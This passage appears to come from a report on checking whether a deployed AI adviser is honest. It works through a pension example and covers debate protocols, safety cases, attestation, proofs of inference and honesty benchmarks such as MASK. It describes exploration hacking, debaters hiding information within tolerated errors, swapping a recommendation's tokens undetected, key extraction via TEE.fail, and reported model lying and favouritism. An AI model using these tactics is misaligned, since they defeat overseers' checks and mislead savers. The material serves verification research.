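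The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, a judge with little computing power can use debate to settle questions far harder than it could settle alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Among debaters with realistic limits on computing power, a dishonest one can use what researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false. But to win, the honest debater has to name an interval that contains a factor, and there is no known way to find one in a reasonable time.

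In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which avoids this by making the first debater write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the version of the method for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next.

1. At each step, the first debater states the probability that the step comes out as "yes".
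2. Both debaters supply a random number, and the sum decides the draw, so neither can fix it alone. The result becomes the next line of the argument.
3. The second debater can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability.
4. The judge then samples that one step many times and rules against the first debater if the stated probability was too far off.

If the claim is true, the first debater has a computationally feasible strategy that wins at least two times in three, whatever the second debater does. The theorem assumes that a change in human judgements shifts the answer by at most K times as much. If K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600. The protocol uses 192 × 150² × log 100 samples for this, which means asking people the same question millions of times. A model of human judgement would have to replace them, and the guarantee would then be about the model. The first debater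 would also have a lot of work. An adviser in that role would have to spell out its complete reasoning about a fund, including the parts nobody disputes.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, goes back to examining one branch of the argument but changes what the second debater has to do. Suppose fund B owns ten office buildings. Both debaters can tell from the accounts that one building is badly overvalued, but not which one. The judge can fully value only one building. In the original game, the prover says that all ten valuations are fair, and the opponent has to pick a building to challenge. Nine times out of ten, the opponent picks a fairly valued building and loses.

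In the new protocol the opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities instead. He gives each building a 90% chance of being fairly valued, but puts the chance that all ten are at almost zero. The prover must choose a building and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is therefore zero, so she too can't profit from a flaw she can't locate.

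Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator whose computing power is not too far above a dishonest prover's can always find probabilities good enough to keep her score low. An honest prover can score higher if she knows the answer to every sub-question her argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. The claim that all ten buildings are fairly valued has ρ = 10, because an error about any one building makes the claim false.

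If the conditions fail, the protocol rejects true arguments as well as false ones, so the saver may lose a correct answer that rests on a long chain of delicate steps. That seems to be the safer way to fail. But the conditions are demanding. In a three-round debate with ρ = 4, an honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/4⁴ = 1/256. For the theorem to guarantee correct answers on more than 95% of questions, both conditions must hold on all but about one question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's work also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts the prover splits a claim into. With ten parts, as for the ten buildings, that factor is about a billion. A trained estimator might need far less work, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

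An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and the last three of the current authors found and corrected the error. Nothing suggests the present version is mistaken, but two rivals who planned to rely on it would be wise to ask for a machine-checked proof.

### From a debate theorem to a deployed adviser

A theorem about the best way to play a game becomes evidence about an adviser only if the adviser has learned to play it that way. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else one would have to show. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It makes four claims:

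- training has brought the agent close to the best possible play;
- an agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases;
- continued training during use keeps the share small;
- the agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The debate theorems mainly support the claim that an agent that plays well makes few mistakes. That claim also depends on human judges, or models of them, having no systematic bias on the small questions that debates end in. A proof can also support part of the claim about training, by showing that the best play is possible without giving the second debater vastly more computing power than the first, but it doesn't show that training will find such play. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater inclined to hide exit charges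 might never raise them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines, though they hope better techniques will change that.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes being low. Suppose a debate-trained pension adviser serves 10,000 savers between rounds of retraining and wrongly recommends B to 1% of them. If each of those 100 savers loses 44,000, the total loss is 4.4 million out of a billion invested. An insurer might consider that low stakes, but the 100 savers would not, and they would have no way of knowing that they were among those affected.

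*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* objects to all of this work on alignment safety cases. Engineers in industries such as aviation use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system that already exists. The criticism applies only partly to the sketch, because the sketch includes training during use.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Buhl and colleagues cite studies in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but report that this improvement had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information. A pension adviser that has read fund documents the saver hasn't read is an example of the more favourable case.

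Buhl and colleagues also define "honest" differently, as giving correct answers. They count an answer as correct if human judges would reach it after hearing every possible argument and counterargument. An adviser that privately disagreed with the judges' conclusion would therefore win the debate by stating it anyway. So debate aims at truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues recommended, and faces the same problem of who judges what is true.

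Debate also leaves room to mislead with true statements. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose one that serves some other purpose. They studied doubly-efficient debate, where the judge has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. A debater can shift every probability slightly within that tolerance, win as often as before, and pass on information unrelated to the debate. Each step carries only a little information, but the total grows with the number of steps. They propose that the opponent also check for errors that consistently lean the same way over a series of steps, which limits these shifts but gives the judge more work.

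Their result concerns information in a mathematical model, and they didn't test whether that information sways anyone. In the pension example, the same thing could happen without hidden code. An adviser could defend the true claim that fund B has a lower exit charge than most funds, include B's three-year record among the supporting facts, and win the debate without giving the judge any reason to object.

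## Does a result about the reviewed system hold for the deployed one?

A review of the pension adviser covers the copy of the code, weights and system prompt that the operator handed over. The server that answers savers might be running something else, though cryptography can do a lot to rule that out. Even if the server runs exactly what the reviewer saw, the adviser might still give bad advice because a different kind of saver has started using it or a fee table has gone out of date. Cryptography does almost nothing about an outdated fee table.

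### From source code to a running server

Reviewers read source code, but a server usually runs machine instructions that a compiler has built from it. In 2020, attackers exploited this gap at SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. When a build started, their malware replaced a file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards, so even a line-by-line review of the company's stored source code would have found nothing. SolarWinds signed the altered build and shipped it to as many as 18,000 customers.

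The standard defence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Most programs don't build this way at first, because compilers tend to record details such as the build time and folder name. Once the programmers have removed such differences, the reviewer can build the adviser on his own computer and compare its hash with the operator's. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. If the two hashes match, the operator's program came from the code the reviewer read, provided the compiler is sound. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a corrupt compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it builds, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. If the reviewer and the operator both used the same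 corrupt compiler, their hashes would still match.

Nobody can rebuild the weights in this way. Repeating a training run costs about as much as the original, and the result would probably differ because chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. A hash can still identify which weights the reviewer examined, but he has to trust the operator's account of how they were trained. The theorems about training in the previous section therefore don't automatically apply to those weights. Proofs of training are meant to verify the operator's account, though they are at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, it took about 131 seconds to prove the part of the computation it covers on 512 tokens. Training a modern language model uses trillions of tokens, so a proof of this kind could only cover a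 sample.

A saver's phone can check what a distant server is running by requesting an attestation, which is signed evidence from the server's hardware. As the server starts, a protected part of the chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. That software can then hash the weights and the system prompt as it loads them. The phone sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a private key that only the chip holds. The phone checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the reviewed version. Without the random number, the operator could save an attestation from the reviewed version and replay it after changing the prompt.

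Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It adds that the protection is limited against people with physical access to the machine, which the operator may well have. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date machines, and anyone who has such a key can sign a false attestation report. The workshop report also describes current versions of the technology as generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

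Attestation also covers only what somebody chose to measure. If the program fetches its prompt each morning from a database that the marketing department edits, the department can change the prompt without changing the hashes.

A saver who receives a valid hash still can't tell whether other savers get the same one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, addresses this with a public log. Apple adds a hash of every production version to the log, which it can extend but not secretly rewrite, and publishes the software itself for researchers to inspect. The phone sends its request only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. A pension operator with a similar log couldn't quietly give regulators one version and savers another, because both would have to appear in it. However, someone has to read the log. Apple also makes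 the chips and controls the keys, so the system is less reassuring to a user who distrusts Apple. And because Apple designed the system to protect privacy, it does not check whether the answers are true.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights (the sealed envelope described in section 3) and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from a given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that this would expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the user.

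Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a product in the 1970s. Suppose matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the operator claims that W × X has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes

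W × (X × r) = W × (17, 23) = (63, 143)

(claimed product) × r = (63, 145)

The results differ, so the claim is false. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one almost never does if the checker draws r from a large enough range. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual way of computing the product takes 125 billion multiplications, while checking it takes 75 million.

Proofs of inference apply related tests to every step of a model. The operator first commits to all the intermediate numbers. Hashing that commitment then produces the random challenge, so the operator can't choose errors that happen to pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the soundness error of one such system, roughly the chance that a false claim survives the challenges, at 2^−103.

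The table compares that system with the older zkLLM and with FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

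| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active per token) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on one GPU, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 s |

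These times have fallen fast. VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama 4 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving still takes far more computing time than answering. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. That would be a heavy burden on a free chatbot, but Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which a saver with 44,000 at stake could reasonably pay.

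The proofs cover an integer version of the model. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result, and one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a check in which none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice at every token. Sable's integer model agrees with the original's top choice at 86.3% of positions. So an operator who wants exact proofs has to serve the integer version, and the reviewer has to review that version too, since the result of an honesty test on the original might not hold for the integer one.

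Exactly what a proof covers matters a lot for advice. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve reply that has been cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. Suppose the adviser writes "Both funds would suit you. The operator earns a commission on fund B", and a filter removes the second sentence. The saver would receive a valid proof without the disclosure. A Sable proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends, so it would expose the cut.

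*FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by checking a random sample of the ordinary floating-point computation. The design also commits to hidden system prompts, so that an auditor who has read the prompt could confirm that it is still in use. To limit the computation needed for proofs, it tolerates some violations. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without breaking the guarantee, and even the strictest setting Song evaluates allows almost 10%. Changing a single "A" to "B" in a 300-token recommendation alters only 0.3% of the tokens, and the model would then generate the rest of the reply as though "B" were its own output. Song says the system doesn't protect against such small changes. That limit seems sensible when the worry is a provider saving money with a cheaper model, but changing one word of a recommendation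 can be enough to earn a commission.

Other researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for sampled layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. If an operator tampers with one layer out of 80 and the checker samples four at random, the checker misses the tampering 95% of the time.

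Anyone who relies on these proofs also has to trust the proof software. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's designers proved their protocol correct in the proof tool Lean, but don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so he recommends the current version of Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

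### A certified liar

Suppose training has taught the adviser to recommend fund B even though its internal assessment favors fund A. The operator can still publish a commitment to its weights, log its hash and attach a valid proof to each dishonest recommendation. All of this evidence would be correct, because the saver's advice did come from the adviser that the operator named.

Proof that the reviewed and deployed systems are identical is still useful, because it stops an operator from submitting one adviser for review and deploying another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running a model in protected hardware during both evaluation and deployment, and checking that the code and weights match. But they note that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so evaluators may be unable to verify many important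 properties of a model even when they are certain it is the deployed one.

Harack (2026) goes further in *AI Verification*, writing that developers could use the same hardware to show credibly that their models won't lie to customers and regulators in their written reasoning. The hardware could show that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but that would not establish that the test measures lying.

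### The same adviser under changed conditions

Even if every hash matches, the operator can slant the advice by choosing when to update the fee table. Suppose funds A and B each charged 0.5% at the time of the review, and both later cut their fee to 0.3% on the same day. The operator enters B's new fee that afternoon and A's three months later. In the meantime, the adviser tells every saver that B is cheaper. Each figure was correct when the operator entered it, and the proof that commissions don't affect the ranking still holds.

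A program can guard against this by storing a date and a signed fact sheet with every fee and refusing to compare funds when either sheet is too old. Documents are harder to control, because B's manager can pay for a glowing article and an adviser that searches the web may repeat it. Song explicitly excludes the truth of material from outside tools. A proof of inference could still help an investigator afterwards by showing that the article was in the model's input when it answered.

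A change in who uses the adviser can do as much damage. Suppose it misleads 1% of savers under 50 and 20% of those aged 50 or over, perhaps because its training data rarely mentioned exit charges. If 5% of savers are in the older group, testers who sample typical users will measure an error rate of about 2%. If the operator then signs up several employers with ageing workforces, so that half of the savers are in the older group, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the adviser itself hasn't changed.

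The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed system to change and, for a language model, one of the most powerful. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised, had bypassed its review process, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

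Grok misbehaved again within two months, praising Hitler in a series of posts in July. xAI blamed an update to code outside the underlying model, which had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The old instructions were live for 16 hours. By then, outsiders had noticed a new line in the published prompts that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and xAI removed it. Publishing the prompts let people examine them, but a file on GitHub doesn't show which prompt a server has loaded. Linking the published prompt to the deployed one would require an attestation or a commitment that covers the prompt.

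The same month, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison looked through its prompt and found no instruction to do so. According to xAI, the model could identify the company that built it and searched for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. This resembles an adviser that favours its operator without being told to. Reading the prompt, or proving that it hadn't changed, would not have revealed the behaviour.

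Users noticed both outbursts because they were bizarre. A new line favouring fund B would affect answers to people who asked about funds, and those answers would look normal.

### When to review again

Repeating the whole review after every change would be too much work, because some parts, such as fee tables, may change daily. It makes more sense to ask which earlier results depended on the part that changed.

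| Change | Results that lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Routine fee update | None, if the program checks dates and sources | An automatic check of the new entries |
| New fund or new kind of charge | The claim that the ranking reflects what savers pay | A review of the specification |
| Edited ranking or filter code | Proofs about that code | The proofs and the build |
| Edited system prompt | Everything learned from the model's answers | Tests and probability bounds |
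| New or compressed weights | Everything about the model, including what probes found | The whole review of the model |
| New document collection | Tests that used the old documents | Checks of what the search returns |
| New group of savers | Error rates for typical savers | Tests on the new group's questions |
| Higher commission on B | None | Tests on choices between A and B |

In the last row, the adviser is the same as before, but a higher commission gives the operator more reason to deliberately mistime its fee updates or find a gap in the specification. An earlier clean result therefore deserves less weight.

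Medical regulators have a workable model for the routine cases. The US Food and Drug Administration lets companies that make AI-based devices submit a plan with their original application, listing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. A pension operator could agree on a similar plan with its reviewer, and hashes in a public log would then reveal any unplanned change. The hashes wouldn't reveal a new group of savers, so someone also has to monitor who uses the adviser and what they ask.

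### When the parties distrust each other

Suppose a trade union and an employers' federation run a pension scheme together and must share one AI adviser, which each suspects the other of influencing. They could each build the program from source on their own computers, compare hashes, watch a technician load the program onto a server, and put their own seals on the case. This is slow but needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. American arms inspectors relied on physical access for two decades outside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, where they x-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile.

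Testing the adviser together is harder, because the operator wants to protect its weights and the union wants to keep its test questions secret. An operator who knew the questions could train the adviser to pass. Harack describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently demonstrated a way around this problem. The parties could inspect the testing code together, and protected hardware then ran it on private data from several organisations. In the pension case, the weights and the questions would both go into the hardware, and only the agreed results would come out.

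The parties could also check answers afterward. The server would log every question and reply, and a machine that both sides trust would rerun a random sample. If 300 reruns all matched, tampering with more than about 1% of answers would be unlikely, as with the 300 random questions in section 6. But an operator who tampered with only one answer in a thousand would escape detection about 74% of the time. The check also requires a language model to give the same reply when a question is rerun, and the workshop report describes several reasons why models often don't.

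How much these methods can be trusted depends on who might cheat. Harack thinks protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models and that the demonstrated method could work at scale today, but he wouldn't rely on it against the United States or China. For state secrets he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Each side would commit to its computations as it runs them, and later bring the data to the centre for checking. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the opponents are well-resourced states, conclude that most of the methods they survey need years of research. A pension operator is a much weaker opponent than a state, but the low price of the TEE.fail equipment suggests that the gap in their capabilities is smaller than one would like.

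In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that verification still works if one layer fails. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical layers until research advances, but that the layers that rely on people need little preparation. Whistleblowers could also report what no hash can show, such as the commercial motive behind Practice Fusion's pain alert.

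Baker and colleagues leave open whether a verified technical rule achieves its purpose. The union and the federation would face the same difficulty in choosing a test of honesty. They might never agree on one, but they don't have to, because each can write its own questions, keep them secret and run them on the sealed machine. If the union's test finds a slant towards B that the federation's test misses, both will at least know that the two results concern the same adviser.

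## What do behavioural honesty tests show that proofs do not, and the reverse?

If the union asks the sealed adviser which fund charges less and the adviser says B, the fact sheet shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the adviser lied or had the wrong figure. Behavioural honesty tests are meant to tell these apart by asking about the same fact under different conditions. They need no access to code or weights, and they cover the whole adviser, including combinations of prompt and weights that looked harmless when reviewers read them separately.

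### How MASK works

The best-known test of this kind is MASK, short for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,500 examples, with 1,000 published and 500 held back to detect models that had learned the public ones. Each example has a proposition, its true answer, neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false.

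Suppose the proposition is "Fund A has a lower annual fee than fund B", and the pension adviser learned both fees in training.

1. A tester asks three separate times which fund has the lower fee, giving the adviser no reason to lie. She then asks two related questions, such as which fund would take more out of 100,000 in a year. If all five answers fit together, they count as the adviser's belief.
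2. In a new conversation, the system prompt tells the adviser that it speaks for B's sales team, which is behind on its monthly target. A saver writes that she will take whichever fund is cheaper.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads each reply and works out which fund it calls cheaper.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the truth to score accuracy.

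| Answers without pressure | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is cheaper | "A is cheaper" | Honest | Accurate |
| A is cheaper | "B is cheaper" | Lie | Accurate |
| A is cheaper | "Both are good value" | Evasive | Accurate |
| B is cheaper | "B is cheaper" | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | "B is cheaper" | No belief, so no lie | No belief |

MASK tests only for explicit falsehoods. Of the five answers in section 2, it would catch the plain lie but miss the misleading truth, the silence and the claim made without belief.

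The usual headline score on MASK is the share of examples without a lie, so evasion and ignorance both improve it. An adviser that answered everything with "Both are good value" would score 100%, so a good score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from evasion. The lowest lie rate in the 2025 results was 13.1%, from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. It was openly honest in only 13.9% of examples and had accurate beliefs in 23%, so it probably told few lies because it had few stable beliefs to contradict.

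The examples apply six kinds of pressure. Scale AI's *MASK*, a public ranking based on the 500 unpublished examples, gives their shares:

- The system prompt supplies facts and encourages a false account of them (27%).
- The situation gives the model a reason to deny a well-known fact (20.6%).
- A user asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods (20.6%).
- A user asks for disinformation (12.4%).
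- The model has already said something false and has to decide whether to repeat it (11%).
- The task tempts the model to invent or alter statistics (8.4%).

An adviser that reads fees from a fact sheet belongs in the first group. MASK skips the neutral questions for this group because the model already has the facts in its prompt.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often. Adding a system prompt that told the model to be honest helped only somewhat, raising Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 percentage points.

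Scores then rose quickly. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking did not lie in 95.3% of examples, compared with 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of this rise may reflect the age of the test, since the people who wrote the pressure prompts tried them on seven older models.

The table shows lie rates that developers reported in 2026. The Grok figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, and the Claude figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's charts.

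| Model | Version of the test | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI's modified MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI's modified MASK | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MASK | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MASK | 9.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | MASK | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | "MASK-Rectified" | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | "MASK-Rectified" | 1.90% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a slightly higher lie rate than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 but a lower rate than the other models in the comparison.

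These figures are hard to compare across developers. xAI changed the grading between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% reflects a more honest model. The meaning of "honesty" also varies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports an honesty score of 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, rising to 38.0% when the model's internal activity is adjusted as it runs. Ren and colleagues found that the same model lied in 23.5% of examples and was openly honest in 18.8%. The 20.8% is therefore probably the share of openly honest answers, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model lied in all the others.

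The score also depends on which model judges the answers. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, an open version of the test, lets users choose the judge model and how often to repeat each question. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the results matched their automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. Today's judges may be better, but their errors could still matter when the gap between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 is only about six points. Sampling error is a smaller worry, since a score near 95% on the 904 examples that Anthropic used is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way.

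Other pressure tests are less encouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 technical report, summarises an earlier experiment modelled on MASK in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) asked models to estimate figures from hospital data, first neutrally and then with prompts that pushed for a negative answer. Newer models were more accurate when asked neutrally, but their estimates moved more under pressure. Developers can train on MASK's public examples and similar situations, so an improvement on MASK may not carry over to an unfamiliar subject such as pensions.

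A score also has to be good enough for its intended use. In 2025 xAI made a lie rate below 50% on MASK its condition for releasing a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The version on the forum LessWrong adds that Grok Code Fast 1 had a lie rate of 71.9% soon afterwards, and that xAI released it anyway, reasoning that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. MASK measures something much closer to a pension adviser's lies, but a 50% limit would still be useless to a saver.

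### Omissions, guesses and false premises

Anthropic uses an automated audit to test for some of what MASK leaves out. The audit runs a model through about 1,600 scenarios, twice each, and a judge model scores the transcripts. One measure is whether the model omits facts that the user would clearly find important, which would include the commission. Opus 5 did much better on this measure than earlier models. Another measure, "self-serving bias", covers subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer. The pension problem is similar, but there the operator gains from a sale of B, so testers would have to write scenarios about favouring the operator.

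Other tests cover claims that a model makes without good grounds. AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions from 41 topics, which they must answer without looking anything up. It adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for an error, and gives nothing for declining to answer. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.49 for Opus 5, which was right 11% more often than Opus 4.8 but also made up answers 6% more often. Under this rule, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure of the answer, so a model can improve its score while giving users more false answers. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

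*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores observable behaviour rather than belief. It uses a fixed set of borderline questions to test whether a model declines to answer when it should, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. An adviser that claimed B's manager will stay for ten years would lose marks on such a test, whatever it believed. xAI compared confidence with accuracy on very hard exam questions and found that the typical gap fell from 58 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Grok 4.20.

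A model can exploit a saver's mistake by agreeing with it. A saver might ask, "Since B has the lower fee, how much will I save?" when B's fee is not lower. On a test of such false premises, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports an honesty rate of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, well below its 95.4% on MASK.

Two tests of the same fault can give very different results. Grok 4.20 changed its answer only 4% of the time when a user suggested a wrong one. But when xAI gave it pairs of conversations that differed only in the opinion the user expressed, its replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs. The first test uses questions with a definite answer, such as "Which fund charges less?", while the second uses matters of opinion, which are closer to "Which fund is right for me?" An operator could therefore truthfully advertise the 4% figure even if most of its savers ask the second kind of question.

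### Training a model to confess

A model's own account of what it did can also be evidence. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it whether its reply had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its self-reports matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, although nobody had trained it for this.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models to admit when they break instructions. A version of GPT-5 Thinking learned to follow each answer with a confession, a report on which instructions it was supposed to obey and whether it had done so. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could lower the reward for the answer. Otherwise, admitting a fault could lower the model's reward, and training would teach it not to admit faults. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model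 broke an instruction and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. A model that rarely broke instructions would do well on this measure even if it never confessed, so interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the model broke instructions.

A confession from the pension adviser might read, "I was asked to compare costs and left out the charge for leaving fund B." That would be very useful to an auditor, and the operator could hardly object that outsiders had misread its model. But a grader has to score confessions during training, and it can reward an honest one only where it can tell what the model did wrong. Nobody can check the value of the office buildings from section 6, so there the adviser might learn to confess whatever a grader would suspect. And an adviser that has come to believe B is the better fund would not confess to saying so, because it would be stating what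 it believes.

### What no lies in 3,000 questions means

Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to the adviser and find no lies. If it lied with probability p each time, independently, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)^3,000

If an adviser lied on 0.1% of questions, the chance of seeing no lies in 3,000 questions would be about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore be 95% confident that the lie rate is below roughly 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this bound is three divided by the number of questions.

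An assistant that gives ten million answers a day could tell 10,000 lies a day and still be within a bound of one lie per 1,000 answers. To lower the bound to one lie a day, testers would need about 30 million answers without a lie.

The questions also have to be independent, and asking 300 questions ten times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any of the runs contained one. This raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 26.6% to 42.1%. If every prompt had carried the same 26.6% risk on each run, the rate would have risen to about 95%. So the lies cluster on particular prompts, and repeating a question reveals little about untested ones. If testers find no lies on 300 different questions, the result supports an upper bound of 1% on the lying rate, however often they repeat those questions.

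The bound applies only to questions drawn the way the test questions were. If 30 of the 3,000 ask the adviser to choose between A and B, and the rest are about tax and retirement dates, the result only rules out a lie rate above about 9.5% on the choice that earns the commission. The union should make all its questions about that choice. It should also check how many lies the judge misses, because if it misses half of them, every bound doubles.

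The noninterference proof from section 4 allows no exceptions, but it covers only the ranking. A tester who reads the model's explanation can notice a misleading remark even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

### Do the tests measure honesty?

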